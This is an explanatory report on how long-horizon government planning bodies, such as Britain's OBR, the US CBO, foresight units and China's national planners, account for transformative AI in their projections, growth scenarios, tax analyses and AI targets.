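# How long-horizon government planning bodies handle the possibility of transformative AI

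## What long-horizon planning bodies do, and why transformative AI is hard for them

Long-horizon planning bodies are public institutions that plan, project or explore futures 20 or more years ahead. Governments keep them because some decisions outlast any one parliament. A pension promised to a 25-year-old worker comes due four decades later, and a power station or a school lasts about as long. Most of these bodies write documents but cannot decide policy, so their influence depends a good deal on who has to respond to those documents. They now have to decide what to write about artificial intelligence (AI), which could change the economy and the state much faster than the trends they usually work from.

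### The kinds of body

National plan writers set out what a government intends to achieve. Indonesia's parliament approved a plan for 2025 to 2045 on 20 August 2024, according to the planning ministry's notice, Bappenas' *Ratification of Long-Term Development Plan Bill an Important Foundation*. The plan has the force of law. Its five targets concern income per head, poverty, influence in the world, the competitiveness of the workforce and greenhouse gas emissions, according to a United Nations summary, UNEP's *Law of the Republic of Indonesia Number 59 of 2024* (2024). Other planners have to respond to the plan, which VOI's *Bappenas Boss Says RPJPN Has A Strategic Role* describes as the guide for regional plans, the national government's medium-term plans and even companies' planning documents.

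A fiscal watchdog is an independent office that examines whether a government can afford its policies over time. Britain's is the Office for Budget Responsibility, which dates from 2010. Every two years it projects tax, spending and debt 50 years ahead, most recently in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), and a charter requires the Treasury to respond.

Foresight units explore possible futures to inform policy, usually without forecasting which will happen. In the UK, a team in the Government Office for Science does this work. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) looks only four years ahead, while the foresight unit of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published global scenarios for 2035. The office encourages British departments to use the AI scenarios to test their policies, but the document carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

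At least once a term, the Finnish government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* prepares parliament's reply. The committee is a standing committee of 17 members, founded in 1993. It also chooses its own subjects to study, and its studies tend to look about 20 years ahead. One covered the transformation of society from 2018 to 2037, and another, in 2025, covered humanoid robots up to the 2040s.

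Wales has the most detailed rules about responding to recommendations. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, ministers appoint a commissioner to protect future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can review a public body, require information from it and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response with reasons. This duty covers only recommendations that come out of a review, not those in the general report that the commissioner writes once in each electoral cycle. One such report is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), which calls for plans covering the next 50 years as well as the next five. Although the duty did not apply, ministers replied to it in Hutt (2025),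 *Welsh Government response to the Future Generations Commissioner’s Future Generations Report*, which gave an initial answer and promised to consider each of the 50 recommendations in more detail that autumn.

Intelligence agencies have also employed long-range forecasters. In the United States, the Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a report published about every four years on how the world might change over the following 15 to 20. The series began in 1997, according to QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, and was written for future policymakers, who could use or ignore it. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group. Her office, ODNI, said in a fact sheet that a draft of the 2025 edition had broken professional standards to push a political agenda. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025)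 also reported the plan to eliminate the group. The QOSHE article treats the decision as censorship.

### Plans, projections, scenarios and forecasts

These bodies publish plans and forecasts, which readers easily confuse. A plan states what a government wants to achieve, such as Indonesia's income target for 2045. A forecast predicts what will happen, and events prove it right or wrong.

A baseline projection is the single path that a body calculates by assuming unchanged policy and a chosen set of trends. It is an odd object, because its authors may be nearly certain that it will not come true. The Office for Budget Responsibility finds that British debt eventually rises without limit on almost every path it calculates, and adds that future governments would almost certainly step in before that happened. The calculation is useful because it measures how much policy would have to change.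 (The office's own name for its central path is "baseline scenario", though it works as a baseline projection.)

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. Foresight staff normally write several, choose them to differ sharply, and ask how a given policy would fare in each. A government can have several scenarios and still plan for only one. The foresight unit in the Finnish prime minister's office says it explores several possible developments, yet SGI, a comparison of how well countries govern themselves, judged Finland's central planning rigid and inclined to follow one trajectory.

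The right planning tool depends partly on how much is known about the problem. Under risk, planners can list the possible outcomes and estimate their odds from past frequencies. For example, British fiscal forecasters assume in one projection that a major economic shock occurs every nine years, in line with recent history. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty, and that planners should therefore use scenarios. That claim is a little too strong for AI, because tests of current systems can narrow some questions, such as which office tasks a company could automate next year. These tests help much less in predicting how AI will have changed a country by 2050. The OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*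 calls the long-term implications "largely unknown".

### What transformative AI means

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which was deciding whether to spend heavily on the risks of AI. It means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI system could meet by any one of three routes:

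- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- It could itself be the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Coefficient Giving's later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, stresses that the term means something much larger than what people usually call a transformative technology or a "4th industrial revolution".

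Unlike transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. It is broadly AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary in ways that matter to planners. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND Europe, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The report contrasts this with OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work and so arguably includes physical labour. Other researchers require the abilities of a well-educated adult, or the ability to do AI research better than most human experts. These differences are one reason why some people think AGI is decades away while others think it has already arrived. AI could also be transformative without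 being AGI since, as Karnofsky pointed out, a system could transform the world through a few areas of science and be poor at much else.

A discontinuity is a break from the past trend large enough that extrapolating the trend misleads. The change must also be fast and lasting. If AI remade the economy over 80 years, planners could adjust each edition of a national plan a little, and their extrapolations would be only slightly wrong. A deep recession is not a discontinuity if the economy soon returns to its old path. An economy that grows by 1.5 per cent a year, about the long-run rate in the British projections, doubles in roughly 47 years. At 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would double in just over seven, and a 50-year projection based on the old rate would be badly wrong within a decade.

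In late 2026, the leading AI systems can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They pass professional examinations in law and medicine, write working software from plain instructions, and outperform experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a person. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of task that the best models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, when there were already early signs of models completing tasks lasting weeks. The measure covers only software, and abilities remain uneven across fields, but they are clearly increasing, and the February figure is now ten months old.

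### Why it is hard to plan for

Most long-term plans are based on variables that change slowly, above all population. Everyone who will draw a British state pension in 2075 has already been born, so statisticians can say with some confidence that the country will be older. The official projection shows the median age rising from 40 in 2025 to 49 in 2075. Forecasts of slow variables can still change considerably. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions of the British fiscal projections, the expected population in 2074 fell by around 10 million, mostly because statisticians now assume lower migration. Planners can handle even a revision this large by putting the new population into the same model and running it again.

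To project tax and spending, the Office for Budget Responsibility estimates what an average person pays and receives at each age, then multiplies by the number of people who will be that age. Tax payments peak in the working years because that is when people earn wages. If transformative AI led to machines doing most of the work, the projections could still be wrong even with an exactly correct population forecast, because the link between age and tax paid would have changed. The office raises a mild version of this problem, which is that AI could shift national income from wages towards profits, which the UK taxes less.

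AGI could affect more than tax. Negele and colleagues describe how it could lift the limit that the supply of human workers places on economic growth, give some states a military advantage that might prove decisive, and speed up scientific research, including AI research. A ministry that plans schools, a navy or a research budget for 2045 makes assumptions about all of these, often without writing them down.

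The timing of transformative AI is also uncertain. Negele and colleagues judge that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or sooner, but may take much longer. Indonesia's current plan covers that whole decade. Ten years before their estimate, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and thought very high uncertainty was the only defensible position. Expectations have since moved quickly, and not only among enthusiasts. In 2025 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected it in 2026.

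Extrapolations from measured trends also disagree. In December 2025 Negele and colleagues used METR's finding that the length of task AI could manage doubled every seven months, which would bring month-long software tasks by 2031. The two figures that British officials cited six months later imply a doubling about every three months. If that pace continued from February 2026, AI would manage month-long tasks in early 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and neither extrapolation shows when, or whether, the wider economy would follow. Still, a four-year difference on a simple, well-measured quantity is large for a body that revises its projections every two years, and even more so for one that writes a plan every twenty.

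Planning bodies also tend to expect continuity. *Global Discontinuity*, a critique of mainstream scenario work, attributes this tendency to scientific caution, closeness to policymakers, a preference for what models can handle, and theories that assume gradual change. Some of that caution is sensible. If a finance ministry counted on an AI boom to pay for pensions and the boom didn't come, its successors would have a larger debt and less time to deal with it. But a ministry that ignored the possibility of a boom could find that its main tax base had shrunk before its next long-term review.

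There are five views on what planners should do about transformative AI. Some planners treat AI as another source of gradual growth and adjust their baseline projections slightly. Some governments make AI a target in the national plan, to be built and adopted by a set year. Foresight units tend to treat it as a set of scenarios without probabilities. A fourth group argues that planners should plan for transformative AI because it is plausible enough and its consequences are so large. A fifth group looks for robust plans, which perform acceptably across many futures even if they are the best in none. These groups disagree about planning as well as AI, and evidence can help with three of the questions that divide them: whether long-range planners foresaw past disruptions, whether foresight changes what governments decide, and whether anyone can revise a plan as fast as AI changes.

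## The first view: AI as one more source of gradual growth

Fiscal watchdogs in Britain and the United States treat AI as a small addition to the growth rate. On this view, AI resembles electricity or the computer, which made countries much richer over many decades, and planners can allow for it by raising the growth rate they already use. The effect of a higher rate depends on where it enters the calculation and what the forecasters hold constant.

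### How to project an economy 50 years ahead

The July 2026 projections from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) start with official figures for the number of people of each age in every year to 2075. The OBR estimates what share of each age group will be working or looking for work, allowing for trends such as later retirement. It then calculates total hours worked by assuming unemployment of just over 4 per cent and an average working week of about 32 hours. The workforce hardly grows over the 50 years, so almost all economic growth has to come from productivity, meaning output per hour worked.

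Productivity can rise because workers have more capital, such as machines, buildings and software. It can also rise because the economy uses its labour and capital more efficiently. Economists call that efficiency total factor productivity (TFP), and it depends on technology, knowledge and skills. The office puts these pieces together in a standard model of long-run growth:

Y = A × M^0.23 × G^0.10 × L^0.67

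Y is output, M is private capital, G is public capital, L is hours worked and A is TFP. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If people worked 10 per cent more hours with no extra machines, for example, output would rise by about 6.6 per cent. Rewriting the formula in growth rates and subtracting the growth of hours gives the method known as growth accounting:

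productivity growth = TFP growth + 0.23 × growth of private capital per hour + 0.10 × growth of public capital per hour

In the office's long-run figures, productivity grows by about 1.5 per cent a year. Total factor productivity contributes 1.0 percentage point of this, private capital about 0.4 and public capital a little over 0.1. Productivity growth averages 1.4 per cent over the whole period because it starts at 1.0 per cent in 2030-31 and takes ten years to reach its long-run rate.

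The capital terms mostly follow from TFP. When better technology raises output, firms can profitably use more equipment, so the Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that private capital settles at a fixed share of output. If all capital kept pace with output, each extra point of TFP growth would eventually add 1.5 points to productivity growth (one divided by the two-thirds exponent on labour). A 50-year projection of living standards therefore depends very heavily on TFP, which the office sets by assumption because the model does not explain it. The office has TFP growth rising from 0.8 per cent a year to 1.0 per cent after 2030-31, partly as the effects of Brexit fade and partly as the effect of AI grows. It does not say how much of that 0.2 point rise comes from AI.

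The office then applies its age-by-age estimates of tax and spending. On unchanged policy, spending before interest rises from 40 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year, to 49 per cent in 2075-76. Most of the increase goes on health and pensions. Revenue stays at about 41 per cent. Debt then follows a simple rule:

change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

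The debt ratio is debt as a share of GDP, r is the interest rate on government debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and the primary deficit is borrowing before interest. The office assumes that r will exceed g by about half a percentage point in the long run. With debt at 95 per cent of GDP, that gap adds only about half a per cent of GDP to debt each year. The primary deficit adds more, reaching about 7 per cent of GDP by the end of the projection, and debt climbs from 95 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300 per cent. Faster growth slows this rise by increasing g, and it can also shrink the primary deficit if governments don't spend the extra revenue.

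### How much growth the watchdogs credit to AI

The OBR's briefing paper *Forecasting productivity* (2025) gives a central estimate that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from under 0.1 to 0.8. After ten years, an extra 0.2 points a year would leave the economy about 2 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and 0.8 points would leave it about 8 per cent larger.

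Economists can produce a spread this wide from a single formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which use the same formula for AI's effect on TFP and reach very different conclusions. In outline, the formula multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Two illustrative ten-year cases, neither of them absurd, show how much the result depends on the inputs. If AI affects tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP and cuts their cost by 15 per cent, TFP rises by 0.75 per cent in total, or less than 0.1 points a year. If AI affects tasks worth 25 per cent of GDP and cuts their cost by 30 per cent, TFP rises by 7.5 per cent, or roughly 0.7 points a year.

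The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention, which could be larger. Economists at the US Federal Reserve see generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as both a platform for business and a way to speed up invention (reported in Fortune, 2025).

The Office for Budget Responsibility tests its baseline against two other growth rates, both from recent British history. In the higher-productivity scenario, TFP grows about as fast as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and the office says a larger effect from AI could be one reason. In the lower-productivity scenario, the weak growth since the crisis continues for another half-century.

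| Scenario | TFP growth per year | Productivity growth per year | GDP in 2075-76, compared with baseline | Tightening needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0% in the long run | 1.4% | | 3.8% |
| Higher productivity | 1.3% | about 1.8% | about 17% higher | 1.8% |
| Lower productivity | 0.2% | about 0.2% | about 35% lower | 8.6% |

The last column gives the permanent improvement in the primary balance, starting in 2031-32, that would leave debt at 95 per cent of GDP in 2075-76. TFP growth is 0.8 points below the baseline in the bad case but only 0.3 points above it in the good case, so the scenarios allow much more for disappointment than for a boom.

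Even in the good case, faster growth may reduce debt less than it appears to. Debt in 2075-76 is about 180 per cent of GDP instead of about 300 per cent, but only because the office assumes that governments hold back much of their spending as the economy grows. If spending before interest takes the same share of GDP as in the baseline, debt ends up only slightly lower. The office thinks 180 per cent is probably the lowest that faster growth could bring debt, since public employers compete with private ones for staff and so face higher wage bills when the economy does well.

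The effect on public finances also depends on where AI raises productivity. In a separate scenario, health spending rises only with the population's age and income, without the extra cost pressures that the office normally assumes. Better hospital technology or persistent cost control could bring this about. Debt then reaches about 190 per cent of GDP, so removing these pressures in health alone would help the public finances nearly as much as a return to pre-crisis growth across the whole economy.

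The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for the US Congress, adds less for AI than its British counterpart. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more people and firms adopt generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the supply of workers. Its summary gives no figure for AI, but Lawder and Cowan, reporting for Reuters, put the boost at about 0.1 percentage points a year. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) gives the same figure for 2026 to 2036, and Third Way, another Washington think tank, attributes it to faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP). By 2036 this would make the American economy about 1 per cent larger.

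An effect that small is well within CBO's ordinary margin of error. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that growth in cash terms will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 24 times as wide as the AI effect. The AI figure may be so low because it covers only generative AI applications "currently in production", a phrase CBO uses in a passage that Quartz quotes. If so, it leaves out everything that better models will make possible, and models have improved quickly since.

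CBO has at least calculated how a bigger change in productivity growth would affect debt. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that CBO's 2025 long-term projections put debt at 156 per cent of GDP in 2055, or 113 per cent if productivity grew half a percentage point faster. The outlook has since worsened, and CBO now projects 175 per cent by 2056, according to American Action Forum.

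### What happens to tax if wages shrink

AI could change the public finances by moving income from wages to profits, as well as through growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility's growth scenarios don't cover this shift because they hold workers' and owners' shares of national income fixed, but it examines the possibility in a separate calculation.

The office follows Acemoglu's account of how AI affects labour's share of income. If AI replaces workers in a task, most of the income from that task goes to whoever owns the AI. If AI instead makes workers more productive, wages and returns to capital both rise, so labour's share could move either way. New kinds of work can raise labour's share again. The office estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the British labour force and assist a further 30 per cent. Past experience suggests that labour's share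 will remain stable, since labour income (including employers' contributions and the earnings of the self-employed) has stayed near 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, a period in which computers entered almost every office.

For its calculation the office uses wages and salaries alone, which are about 40 per cent of GDP, and supposes that they fall to 20 per cent by 2075-76 while profits grow to fill the gap. The average tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits. The sums are short:

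- Tax lost on wages: 20 × 46% = 9.2 per cent of GDP
- Tax gained on profits: 20 × 27% = 5.4 per cent of GDP
- Net loss: 20 × (46% − 27%) = 3.8 per cent of GDP

Total tax falls from 38 per cent of GDP to a little over 34 per cent. The loss roughly equals the revenue from Britain's main tax on company profits, and it happens to match the tightening the baseline already requires. The office calls the case highly stylised and places it at the upper end of the scenarios economists have studied.

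Total GDP is the same in this calculation as in the baseline. That isolates the effect of the shift, but it oddly implies that AI takes over work on an enormous scale without producing anything extra. Further arithmetic on the office's figures shows that the lower tax share would bring in as much money as before if GDP were 11 per cent larger. If GDP were 17 per cent larger, as in the higher-productivity scenario, the government would collect about 5 per cent more than in the baseline. Workers would still be much worse off, with wages totalling about 23 per cent of baseline GDP, compared with 40 per cent, so the government would have slightly more money but far more people asking for help. The office mentions other things that could worsen the numbers, including profits that accrue abroad, higher unemployment, and higher interest rates if countries with more AI infrastructure attract capital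 away from Britain.

American economists have begun to study how these effects combine. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses how different mixes of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share would affect federal debt. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he doubted anybody could know how large the productivity gain would be, and that this uncertainty mattered more to policymakers than the growth rate. *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports on research in which higher productivity reduces deficits, but longer lifespans, a shrinking labour force and a possible AI arms race could offset some of the savings.

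### What the range leaves out

None of the watchdogs' growth scenarios comes close to transformative AI. In an illustrative case, not a forecast, an economy grows by 10 per cent a year for ten years instead of the baseline 1.5 per cent, then returns to the baseline rate. It ends the decade at about 2.2 times its baseline size, or (1.10 ÷ 1.015)^10, and stays that much larger. By contrast, the office's higher-productivity scenario takes until 2075-76 to produce a gain of 17 per cent.

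An economy of that size would overturn the earlier calculations. Tax revenue would roughly double even if the wage share halved, and total wages would be about a tenth higher than in the baseline. A debt of 95 per cent of GDP would shrink to about 43 per cent because GDP had grown, provided the government borrowed no more in pounds than before and interest rates did not change. The Office for Budget Responsibility keeps interest rates the same in all its productivity scenarios, but that assumption is doubtful in a boom, when firms would want to borrow heavily to invest and rates could rise.

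Growth could also exceed the range without reaching 10 per cent. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), the economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, rejects Silicon Valley's talk of 10 per cent a year but expects American productivity growth to rise from 1.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, with some help from AI. An extra percentage point of growth a year for 45 years would make an economy over 50 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, three times the gain in the British higher case. Britain's output per hour grew by 3¾ per cent a year between 1946 and 1973, faster than its watchdog's best scenario allows.

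The head of CBO thinks even growth rates well below 10 per cent are out of reach. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports the director's view that growth would have to reach 5 to 6 per cent to steady American debt without changes to tax or spending. People who expect transformative AI would consider that growth modest. The two sides therefore disagree about which growth rates are possible, and a slightly better estimate of AI's effect would not settle the disagreement.

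### The case for a gradual baseline

The best historical argument for the gradual view is that steam, electricity and computers all took decades to show their full effect. All three are general-purpose technologies, which spread through many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign their buildings and methods around electric motors before electricity raised productivity. British output per hour fell slightly between 1761 and 1800, although the industrial revolution had already begun, according to the long-run figures that the Office for Budget Responsibility uses. Economists at the Federal Reserve draw the same lesson for generative AI. Fortune quotes their conclusion that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically been "a protracted" process.

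*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the most developed version of this argument about AI. They distinguish progress in the laboratory from the much slower change in how organisations work. An AI system may pass a medical examination years before hospitals, insurers and regulators let it treat patients on its own. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so a technology can be "normal" and still be important. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, through institutions that people control, which would give planners time to adjust.

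The economic data so far fit this account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a mid-year review for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and overall productivity appeared small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more pessimistic. He told 冯 that the 2026 data showed a fall in American total factor productivity.

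Furman reads the same period differently. In Furman's account, perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it, while others are paying staff to experiment and have little to show for it yet. Productivity could then dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. One would expect weak figures in 2026 whether AI were a modest technology or a very powerful one early in its spread, so they are little help in telling which it is.

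Forecasters also have a political reason for caution, because a baseline has to be neutral between parties and easy for outsiders to check. Outsiders can compare an assumption of 1.0 per cent TFP growth with the historical record, but they have no such check on a guess about machine intelligence in 2060. Politicians would also welcome a generous guess, since a baseline that assumed a boom would make almost any tax cut look affordable. The US administration expects growth of 3.0 per cent a year, according to AEI, against CBO's 1.8 per cent, and Lawder and Cowan describe AI productivity gains as central to the administration's demands for lower interest rates.

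British forecasters have another reason to be wary of optimistic forecasts. Productivity repeatedly fell short of what the OBR predicted, according to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank. In November 2017 the OBR cut its forecast for productivity growth in the final year of the period by 0.6 percentage points, three times what it now expects AI to add annually.

These are good reasons for a cautious central number but much weaker reasons for the narrow range around it, because a watchdog can publish a scenario without staking its reputation on it. The Office for Budget Responsibility already publishes such scenarios for debt paths it considers unsustainable, and officials elsewhere in the British government have written scenarios for AI. The historical argument also supports low growth in the first decade better than in the next four. If AI takes about 30 years to spread, as electricity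 did, its largest effects would fall in the middle of a 50-year projection. The office still projects that TFP will grow more slowly in the 2050s than it did in the 1990s.

### The case for redesigning taxes

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think that governments need to prepare a different tax system. Their paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as machines that can perform virtually all economically valuable work, a stricter test than Karnofsky's. Rich countries rely mainly on taxing labour income, supplemented by consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood warn that if machines replace workers across most tasks, revenue could shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

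They divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and governments have to rely more on taxing what people consume. In the second, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources, for example by using output to build more computing capacity. Human consumption shrinks as a share of the economy, so taxing it may no longer raise enough, and governments might have to tax the AGI systems' accumulation of resources.

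Korinek and Lockwood treat that last tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the resources of AGI systems grow by 10 per cent a year. A government that takes 4 per cent of them each year leaves a base that still grows by about 6 per cent, while one that takes 10 per cent has more to spend now but a base that hardly grows. The right rate therefore depends on how much people value income today over income later. In a shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, add that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as productive capital. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, according to a disclosure in *Public finance in the age of AI*, which adds that the company had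 no input.)

If wages in Britain vanished and profits replaced them, with tax rates unchanged, the government would lose revenue worth 40 × (46% − 27%), or 7.6 per cent of GDP. That would be a severe fiscal crisis, but the government would still collect about 30 per cent of GDP, as long as it could tax the profits. This could be hard for a country whose firms and households buy most of their AI from abroad, since much of the profit might never appear in its tax returns. The calculation also leaves out the cost of supporting people who no longer earn a wage.

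Governments have redesigned their taxes before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the prospect of doing so again with the creation of the welfare state, modern income tax and value added tax, each a response to a major change in the economy. That record could reassure a gradualist, but Weinzierl notes that the response sometimes came late, and a delay would do more harm if the economy changed within a few years. Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State?*, expect more continuity, with AI making taxes easier to administer while the familiar trade-offs between levels of government remain. But they study American state and local finance, and better administration would not make up for a tax base that had moved from wages to profits in another country.

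It isn't the role of fiscal watchdogs to design taxes or to recommend Korinek and Lockwood's. But they are well placed to show what today's taxes would raise if the warning proved right. They already normally assume unchanged policy, and they could apply that assumption to an economy with both much faster growth and a much smaller wage share without predicting either. Dynan and colleagues have started doing this for American debt, while the British office still runs its growth and wage-share scenarios separately.

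## The second view: AI as a target in the national plan

A government that writes AI into its national plan intends to change policy, whereas a fiscal watchdog estimates what AI will do to an economy if policy stays the same. China is the main example of such a government, with nearly a decade of AI targets tied to specific dates.

### How a target-setting plan works

Planners start with a distant goal and work backwards. China's leaders want income per head to reach the level of a "moderately developed" country by 2035, and five-year plans set the milestones on the way. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has 20 headline indicators. Eight, such as the cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP, are binding, and the government divides responsibility for meeting them among ministries and regions. The other 12, which include economic growth and unemployment, are "anticipatory", meaning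 that officials are supposed to create conditions that make the result likely.

Provinces then write their own plans and send them to the central planners, who check that they fit the national one. Each annual plan covers part of the work, and central government money goes first to projects in the five-year plan. Officials review progress halfway through and at the end. If a review shows that the plan should change, the State Council, China's cabinet, can propose an amendment, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and then the legislature's standing committee must approve.

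None of the 20 headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the output of core digital industries, which planners expect to grow from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. The numerical targets for AI come from separate policies.

### China's AI targets, 2017 to 2035

The State Council issued its first national AI plan in July 2017. The English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets out three steps. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 added three more.

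| Target year | 2017 AI plan | "AI Plus" policy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies; core industry above 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Smart devices and AI agents above 70% adoption |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Above 90% adoption |
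| 2035 | | An "intelligent economy" and "smart society", with no figure |

Journalists sometimes reported earlier dates than the plan set. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) has the wrong year in its headline, since the plan's target date for general leadership is 2030.

The money targets imply steady growth. Meeting them exactly would require the core industry to grow by about 22 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025 and 20 per cent a year after that. The plan puts related industries at 1 trillion yuan in 2020, 5 trillion in 2025 and 10 trillion in 2030, which would require growth of 38 per cent a year until 2025 and 15 per cent a year after that. The targets are minimums, but this slowing growth is typical of a young industry as it matures.

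The plan did acknowledge that AI could be disruptive. It listed changes to the structure of employment, privacy violations and challenges to international relations among the possible effects, with expected consequences for economic security and social stability. Caixin Global reported that it also promised research into AI's effect on jobs. But the plan set the same steady timetable for the remedies as for the industry: initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, initial AI laws and the ability to assess AI's security by 2025, and fuller laws by 2030.

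The "AI Plus" policy shifted the emphasis from the size of the industry to the use of AI. The State Council (2025) named six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning ministry, in charge of coordination and told every region and department to adapt the policy to local conditions. The policy lists technical risks, including opaque models, hallucinations (confident false answers) and biased algorithms, and calls for monitoring, warnings and emergency response, but it doesn't mention AGI.

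The adoption targets are a poor measure of how much AI has changed the country. The policy doesn't define the rate, and its "smart terminal devices" include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables. China could get most of the way to 90 per cent as people replace their old phones. An adoption rate also can't exceed 100 per cent, and it counts an assistant that drafts emails the same as an agent that does its owner's whole job.

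National agencies and local governments soon turned the national policy into targets of their own. The planning ministry and the National Energy Administration issued a version for energy, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). The version for manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90 per cent target for 2030 and adds a goal of 250 billion yuan for the city's core "intelligent economy" industries. The city sent this plan to its districts and counties.

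### AGI and risk in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. It is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips (DigiChina *Forum*, 2026). The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina newsletter, 2026) counted 30 mentions of AI in the new plan and found that most of the emphasis had moved to using AI across the economy.

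The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) mentions AGI in one clause. In the official Chinese text, it ends a sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots, groups of cooperating AI systems, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. The clause reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore paths for developing general artificial intelligence". The passage gives no definition, date or measure of success. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or, more loosely, general-purpose AI, and aisafetychina warns that it may not have the English term's connotations. Elsewhere, in a list of brain science projects, the plan calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", also without a date.

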